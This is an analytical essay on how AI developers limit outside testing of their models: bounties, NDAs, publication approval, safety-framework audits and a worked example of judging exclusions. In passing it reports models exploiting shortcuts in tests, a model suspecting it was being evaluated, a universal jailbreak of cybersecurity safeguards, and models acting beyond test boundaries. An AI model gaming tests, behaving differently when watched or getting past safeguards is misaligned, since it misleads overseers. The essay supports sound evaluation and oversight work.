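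In July OpenAI turned this into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000, nearly seven times the reported maximum in the Safety Bug Bounty. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on July 27, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. OpenAI (2026) says it will continue the program with later frontier models and tell participating researchers about changes in scope.

Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement, which under the April terms covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

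OpenAI has good reason to keep a working prompt secret, since publishing it could help someone misuse the model before OpenAI has fixed the flaw. But the April agreement also required secrecy about whether anybody won. If OpenAI announced that "two of 80 participants answered all five questions, and we have blocked both prompts", a criminal would gain very little and the public would learn a good deal about the safeguards. OpenAI could publish such a sentence for each model.

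Even then, a round without a winner would be modest evidence, because it would show only that a vetted group failed on five particular questions under fixed conditions. An attacker could choose other questions, split a request across several conversations or settle for three answers out of five.

### Evaluations before release

Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under an individually negotiated contract that the public rarely sees, and the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

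*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually direct view of OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers. Outside organizations have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work independently for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. By default, OpenAI gives testers a model that is ready or nearly ready for release, and it provides deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it.

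| What some evaluators received | What it lets them find out |
|---|---|
| Early versions of the model | Whether there are problems that OpenAI could still fix before release |
| Versions with fewer safeguards, for biology and cybersecurity | What a user could do with the model after getting past the safeguards |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model is hiding an ability or knows that it is in a test |
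| Some of OpenAI's own results | Where the new model has improved most |
| An arrangement under which OpenAI keeps none of the test data | How the model handles questions that the evaluator wants to keep private |

Three evaluations in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) show how much testers' access matters. In one, METR, a nonprofit, estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete as an agent, measured by the time a human would need. The model at first appeared to manage tasks of about 13 hours, but METR's reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Reviewers who saw only the scores would have reported the first estimate, which was more than twice as high.

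Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it believed that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52 percent of the samples and in none of the comparison cases. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

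The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It used Codex to build a tool that kept the jailbreak working over long exchanges, and obtained forbidden material across all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's choice of requests hardly matters given this success, but it would have mattered a lot if the institute had failed, because the result would have covered only the attacks OpenAI had thought to include.

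These are OpenAI's summaries of other organizations' work. OpenAI doesn't mention refusing any request for access, and the access it lists doesn't include a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its full training records. Its two accounts are therefore better evidence of the access evaluators can get than of the limits on that access.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods instead of testing a model themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Outside reviewers then spent several weeks examining the methods and results. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. OpenAI argues that few organizations outside the big AI companies have the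 equipment to repeat such work. That is a fair reason for a review, but the reviewers still depended on OpenAI's staff to put full effort into the retraining.

Cybersecurity evaluations also have to protect people not involved in them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries in recent tests by two outside partners.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes one bad incentive of a bounty, since an assessor who finds nothing wrong is paid the same as one who finds a problem. Assessors still have an interest in being hired for the next model.

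### Who decides what evaluators publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication, provided the use is noncommercial and discloses no confidential information. They must also get OpenAI's written approval for each publication. Confidential information includes the output of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and everything the evaluator learned by using such a model. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so evaluators bound by it couldn't have disclosed these limits without OpenAI's permission.

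Suppose an evaluator tests an early version of a model in May and finds that it conceals its own mistakes in 8 percent of tasks. OpenAI releases a later version in June, and in July the evaluator wants to publish. Several rules then apply:

- OpenAI never released the May version, so the 8 percent figure is confidential, and the evaluator needs advance written permission to use it.
- The evaluator could repeat the test on the public version. If the figure is now 3 percent, one excerpt exempts that result from confidentiality, but another still requires OpenAI's approval for publishing work done under the contract.
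- Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. The excerpts come from several agreements, so this evaluator's contract may not include it.

If OpenAI approved only the second figure, readers would see a fairly honest model and not learn that the problem had been worse a month before release. They would also miss the drop, which suggests that OpenAI had made progress.

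OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both grounds are reasonable, and penetration testing clients also check draft reports for errors. But the published clause requires approval without limiting the reasons for refusal. A better contract would name the permitted grounds, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days and let the evaluator state publicly that OpenAI had withheld something.

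OpenAI also controls the system card, the report it publishes with a new model. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it prints excerpts that are agreed with the evaluator or written for the card, and has the final say over what goes in. In some cases it writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings and shows it to the evaluator before release.

OpenAI has allowed some unflattering results to be published. It has approved separate reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular, and its own May 2026 account describes both the jailbreak and Apollo's doubts. These publications are good evidence that OpenAI does not block all criticism, but readers can learn little from them about how often it asks for changes, because an evaluator would need permission to disclose the earlier draft.

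### Outside reviews of safety frameworks

An evaluator can test a model without learning whether the company follows its own safety rules. Large developers publish those rules in safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

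One criterion concerned audits and reviews by outsiders:

| Developer | What the framework said about outside review | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A review about once a year of whether the company followed its procedures | 75% |
| OpenAI | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework | 50% |
| Microsoft | Outside review is valuable, with no concrete commitment to an audit | 10% |
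| Google DeepMind | Outside experts might be involved, with no commitment to an audit | 10% |

Anthropic's commitment was narrower than its 75 percent score suggests. Its policy limited the yearly review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons on schedule, written the required report and obtained the right signature, but could not conclude that the test was too easy or the safeguards too weak. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment existed more than how good it was, which helps explain the score.

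While the study was being written, Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The quoted limit on reviews comes from the study's assessment of the framework, so it should be checked against version 3 before being cited as Anthropic's current rule.

All 12 developers scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This is consistent with OpenAI's contracts. The study covers written promises, and a company may behave better than it has promised, so the scores don't show that all 12 have suppressed a report.

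A company can also withdraw or weaken a commitment. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, its framework said only that the company "may" give vetted outside teams fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind made some of its commitments on post-release monitoring less specific between versions of its framework. An outside reviewer who relies on a framework should therefore keep a dated copy.

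### The developers' reasons

Developers give several reasons for these limits, and each justifies some of them better than others.

Microsoft's framework commits the company to publishing a model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification while minimizing "information hazards," meaning facts that could help someone do harm. That risk is a strong reason to withhold a recipe or a working jailbreak, but a weak reason to withhold a score or the number of hours evaluators had.

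OpenAI wants evaluators to publish without exposing its confidential information or intellectual property. An evaluator who reads a model's private reasoning could learn information valuable to a competitor, and without a confidentiality agreement OpenAI would probably give less access. The published clauses go much further than protecting trade secrets requires, because they treat all output from an unreleased model as confidential, even a single wrong answer that reveals nothing about how the model works.

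OpenAI says access to models without safeguards calls for strict controls. These protect the public as well as the company, since someone who stole an evaluator's login could use such a model for real attacks. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate publication so that flaws aren't made public while they can still hurt customers. These security concerns are good reasons to supervise testers or delay publication, but not to prevent publication permanently.

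To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tells researchers to avoid other people's data, keep none of it, and report any they see by accident. This rules out some methods on live systems but hardly affects tests in which the evaluator writes every prompt.

OpenAI's reason for excluding model behavior from its bug bounty in 2023 was that such behavior isn't a single bug, and its 2026 requirement of "discrete" repairs is a milder version of the same argument. The argument has some merit. A programmer can correct the line of code that exposes a customer list, but blocking one jailbreak may leave hundreds of similar wordings that still work. A company that paid for each one would spend a lot of money to learn about the same weakness repeatedly.

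OpenAI's biology program shows that a bounty can work for model behavior if the client defines success in advance. OpenAI set the questions, the starting point and the standard for winning, and it could do the same for other serious harms, such as helping someone break into a power company's network. The company has good reason to limit what it pays for when a behavior is hard to fix, but that difficulty doesn't indicate how dangerous the behavior is.

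### Open, restricted and closed

"Restricted" in this table means that the developer chooses the testers or must approve what they do with the results.

| Area | Open | Restricted | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | OpenAI's core products, Anthropic's internet-facing systems and Microsoft's online services | OpenAI's defenses during its security sprint | Suppliers' systems, under Anthropic's policy |
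| Model behavior | Hijacked agents and leaked secrets at OpenAI; jailbreak reports by email at Anthropic | Universal biology jailbreaks at OpenAI | Rewards for ordinary jailbreaks in OpenAI's public programs |
| Unreleased models | Nothing | Evaluations under contract with OpenAI | Any test by someone whom OpenAI hasn't selected |
| Publication | Reports to other AI companies about flaws they share with Anthropic | Anthropic's security flaws, after written notice; OpenAI evaluations, after written approval | Prompts, answers and findings from OpenAI's biology bounty |
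| Company safety rules | The published frameworks | Anthropic's yearly procedural review, under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed | The quality of Anthropic's tests and safeguards, in that same review |

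## Judging an AI developer's exclusions

A tester, buyer or official who receives a developer's list of exclusions can accept each one, ask for a milder limit, or refuse to rely on the result. The six questions below help with that choice. They combine rules from penetration testing and the EU's bank tests with recent proposals for AI evaluators. They apply to each exclusion separately, because one contract may contain both a sensible limit and an indefensible one.

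### Harm from the test, and milder limits

The first question is what harm the test itself would cause, and a developer that cites danger should be able to describe the accident it fears. Penetration testers who follow PTES ask which systems might crash. Testing a model could hurt someone if its output leaked or an agent left the test environment. A biology test may produce instructions that work, and a hacking test may reach a stranger's server, as Anthropic's did. Testing whether a model conceals its own mistakes is much less risky.

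If the danger is real, a limit on how a subject is tested might still replace a ban on testing it. Britain's NCSC requires a substitute of this kind when a customer excludes a critical component from a test. Among AI evaluators, SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, gives developers only summary statistics, forbids them to train on its questions, and reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if protection against harmful use is inadequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests protecting trade secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A developer should have to explain why such measures wouldn't work before it excludes a whole subject.

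### The claim, and other people's tests

The next step is to compare the exclusion with the claim the developer wants to publish. Leaving the model's financial advice untested does not weaken the claim "our model will not help a novice make a nerve agent", but almost any exclusion weakens the claim "our AI is safe". *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance". According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), France's national institute for AI evaluation similarly advises testers who are short of time to first work out what is relevant to the decision.

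A developer can also solve the problem by claiming less. That may satisfy a buyer, but an official also has to consider people who will never read the claim and could still be harmed.

A developer can leave a risk out of scope without listing it as an exclusion. Readers can find these gaps by checking the scope against the four kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing*: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The paper found that leading developers' policies fully covered only information security. The California and New York laws it reviewed didn't cover social effects at all, so an official who checked only the legal categories wouldn't notice if a scope left them out.

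An exclusion matters less if someone else tests the excluded part. A developer that says this has happened should name the tester, the model version, the date and where to read the results. When a developer hires security testers separately, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the lead auditor see their findings and check that the two tests together leave no gaps.

"Independent researchers can look at it" is a weaker answer, because the terms of service may forbid it. In 2025 Stanford HAI noted that companies' policies didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to study threats to national security. A list of participating organizations can mislead too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models.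 Kenya's institute contributed translations and, later, test tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. Someone told that ten institutes tested a model should ask which of them ran it.

### Approval and reopening

It helps to know who approved the exclusion and whether testers can reopen it once the test has started. A bank's board and an outside authority both approve the scope of a mandatory EU test. An AI developer can at least name a senior person who accepted the exclusion, preferably not the head of the team whose work it protects from testing.

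Reopening the scope matters because testers often can't predict what they will need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, makes this point but warns that granting new access too quickly may expose sensitive systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors remain free to adjust their scope as issues emerge.

The same paper recommends pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions and standards before they see any results. Testers can follow both recommendations if they register the first plan and then record each change to the scope with its date and reason. The record matters because a tester who can change the scope could also drop a question that is going badly. The contract could give the developer three working days to answer a request for more access, and refusals could go to an arbitrator.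 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes protocols for revising the scope and resolving disputes, so at least one developer evidently considers such terms workable.

### What the report will say

The last question is whether the report will state the exclusion, give the reason and narrow its conclusion to match. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit report have a scope section that lists exclusions with their reasons, such as a lack of resources, a test that doesn't apply, or denied access. Readers need the reason because a lack of time suggests a longer test next year, while a refusal by the company may suggest that it has something to hide. *Audit Cards* (2025) would put the scope in a standard record, along with the auditor's identity, methods and access.

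Developers are unlikely to supply all of this unless asked. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports available, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that each contained useful details missing from the other two.

Testers therefore need a contractual right to describe their limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, shows why. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly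 how much of METR's reasoning is missing, even though they can't check it.

The redactions didn't prevent disagreement either. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

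*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. But a footnote states that details of the scope are often unsuitable for publication. If the list of exclusions counts as a detail, the public will see the conclusions without knowing what the audit excluded. The summary should include every exclusion, even if it describes some of them only in general terms.

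### Three exclusions and three answers

Suppose a developer is about to release Model K and wants to publish this claim: "Outside testers found that customers cannot use Model K to cause severe harm, and that our own use of AI is under control." It offers a testing firm six weeks and excludes biological misuse, models that only its staff use, and fine-tuning access, which would let the testers train Model K further on examples they choose.

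| Question | Biological misuse | Internally used models | Fine-tuning access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm could the test cause? | Its output could help someone grow a virus | Trade secrets could leak | Little, if the altered copy stays on the developer's computers |
| Could a limit on method replace the ban? | Not for this firm, which has no biologists | Yes, the testers could read records on the developer's premises | Yes, the developer's staff could do the training to the testers' instructions |
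| Does it bear on the claim? | Yes, on the first half | Yes, on the whole second half | Only slightly, because customers can't fine-tune Model K |
| Does anyone else test it? | A specialist laboratory tested this version in April | No | No |
| Who approved it, and can testers reopen it? | The head of safety; yes | The team that runs these models; no | The head of safety; yes |
| Will the report state it? | Yes | The developer would rather not mention it | Yes |

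The firm should accept the biology exclusion because the danger is real, the firm lacks the right staff, and a qualified laboratory has done the testing. The answer would change if the laboratory had tested an earlier version or kept its results secret. The claim would then have to leave out biology until a qualified tester had published results for the current version.

The firm should refuse to exclude the internal models. They may be more capable than Model K, and they may write code or run experiments with access to the company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. The testing firm should ask to read the internal models' records on site, and it can cite a precedent for outside access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside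 OpenAI, where their work will include checking whether models try to subvert oversight during internal use. If the developer still refuses, it has to drop the second half of its claim, and an official should treat internal use as an open question.

The exclusion of fine-tuning is harder to judge. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so excluding it would seriously weaken a claim about what Model K can do. The developer's claim is about what customers can do with Model K, and customers can't fine-tune it, though someone who stole its weights could. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that access to weights is particularly important for finding risks that tests through the ordinary interface can't identify. The firm can accept the exclusion on the conditions that it ends if the developer sells fine-tuning or releases the weights, and that the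 testers may reopen it if they see signs that Model K is hiding an ability.

The developer agrees to on-site access, and the finished report contains this statement:

> From May 4 to June 12, four of us tested Model K, version 3.1, through the interface that customers use. On the developer's premises, we also read 40 days of records from the two models that only its staff use. The developer removed trade secrets from this report, but none of our conclusions depends on what it removed. We did not test whether Model K could help someone make a biological weapon, because we have no biologists. A specialist laboratory tested the same version for this in April and published its results. We also did not fine-tune Model K. The developer excluded this because customers cannot do it, and its head of safety approved the exclusion. We could have reopened the question but saw no reason to. The exclusion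 ends if the developer sells fine-tuning or releases the weights. Leaving biology aside, we found no way for a customer to cause severe harm with version 3.1. In the records we read, we found no sign that the internal models had evaded staff control. Our conclusions do not cover later versions or a stolen copy.

This claim is weaker than the developer wanted, but an online shop choosing a model for its customer-service chatbot would know how far to rely on it.

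### A minimum standard for evaluators

Testers who object to an exclusion can cite AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, an evaluator needs:

- enough access to the model, with open-ended queries as the minimum and a view of its internal workings as the ideal
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
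- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

The last condition applies most directly to exclusions. A developer can still refuse access, but an evaluator that lets the developer alone decide the scope will struggle to claim independence under AEF-1. The conditions on time and computing power also matter, because a small query quota can keep testers from examining a subject almost as effectively as a ban.

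METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of the standard, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was talking to the company about a job. Bak-Coleman took this case from METR's own disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed it. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar rule.

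Evaluators' hopes of future access are a harder problem. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to accept this model's exclusions quietly, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this. A contract covering several models in advance would reduce the pressure, and so would funding that continues after an unflattering report, which the open letter calls for.

An evaluator's control over the scope is also less useful if the developer controls everything the test runs on. In the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power, data, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the projects had little money, but even a well-funded evaluator can get an unreleased model only from its developer.

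### Where models differ from computer systems

Several of the six questions come from computer security, and the comparison holds only in part.

The strongest reason to exclude a machine from a penetration test is that it belongs to someone other than the client. An AI developer usually can't give this reason for excluding a subject such as biology, because it owns the weights that produce all of the model's output, from chemistry to poems to computer code. Subjects are also harder to separate than machines, since a prompt that defeats the safeguards on hacking may defeat those on biology too. These differences weaken the case for developer-set limits, though customers' private conversations still deserve protection.

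A flaw in a model can also affect every product built on it, whereas the forgotten test server exposed only one shop's customer list. The owners of those products had no say in the test, which is a good reason to give outsiders a voice in the scope. But a published jailbreak can also work in all those products at once, which strengthens the case for letting a developer delay publication.

Models are also unpredictable. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a model that passed last month may behave differently today. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations. Testers limited to 1,000 conversations have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and they would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If the public holds ten million conversations a day, the dangerous answer will appear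 about 1,000 times a day. Limits on the amount of testing can therefore hide a serious problem even when every subject is in scope, which weakens the case for letting the developer set those limits.

Repairs are less certain too, because retraining a model against one jailbreak may leave similar wordings effective and may change behavior that testers have already checked. Some kinds of flaw probably survive retraining much more often than others. This uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping a working attack secret beyond the usual 90 days, but it weakens the case for keeping it secret "until we fix it", which could be forever. Exclusions also need to be reviewed after each major update. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

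Finally, the test results can be dangerous. A report of a software flaw becomes mostly harmless once everyone has installed the fix, but instructions for growing a virus stay dangerous whatever the developer does to its model. This difference, more than any other, supports limits on who runs the test, where the output goes and what the public sees. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for being explicit about a test's purpose, and UK AISI summarizes the institute's advice as stating the method while withholding sensitive datasets and jailbreak details. None of this justifies leaving the subject untested, because criminals won't respect the exclusion.

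### Should the developer choose?

Developers' best argument for setting the limits themselves is that they don't have to give anyone access, so a tester who demands full access may be refused. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI voluntarily signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, likewise says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". Developers can also act faster. A bank has six months to propose the scope of an EU test, and in that time a new AI model may replace the one under discussion. Finally, developers know best which details would help a competitor or a terrorist.

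Because developers grant access voluntarily, they have a strong position when bargaining over what testers see, but that doesn't justify silence about what they refused. A report can say "the company did not let us examine its internal models" without revealing a trade secret. To avoid delay, testers can start on the agreed parts while the two sides argue about the rest.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter accepts redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and it calls for a time limit on the redaction process. That list is generous, since "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything a developer knows. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, a reason that would probably qualify. A time limit would keep a developer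 from delaying a report indefinitely, but the removed evidence could stay secret, so evaluators still need the right to say what is missing.

The case against developers is that they have the most to lose from a bad result, while most of the people at risk have no say. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

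A developer can also deliver less than it voluntarily promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The program that followed in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Mowshowitz concluded that it didn't meet the pledge. One part of the program, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

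Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has also published a list of four areas it wants outside assessors to examine. Such a list is helpful, but anyone relying on the results should ask what it leaves out.

Developers can answer that a pilot is only a beginning and that outsiders also choose scope badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed outside assessment system could miss the most consequential risks. Evaluators also have their own interests, as the job talks at Anthropic illustrate. These are good reasons to use several evaluators and explain each exclusion in writing, but they don't make the developer a better judge of its own omissions.

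For now, developers should propose exclusions, and in most cases they can enforce them. Evaluators should control what the report says about those exclusions and turn down any contract that denies them this control. When a test supports a legal duty, an official should approve the scope, as happens with the EU's largest banks. The European Commission may soon also be able to have someone test the part that a developer left out. That access would come from a draft rule that the Future of Life Institute welcomed in April 2026, which specifies that the Commission's access to models includes their weights, the systems that host them and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.
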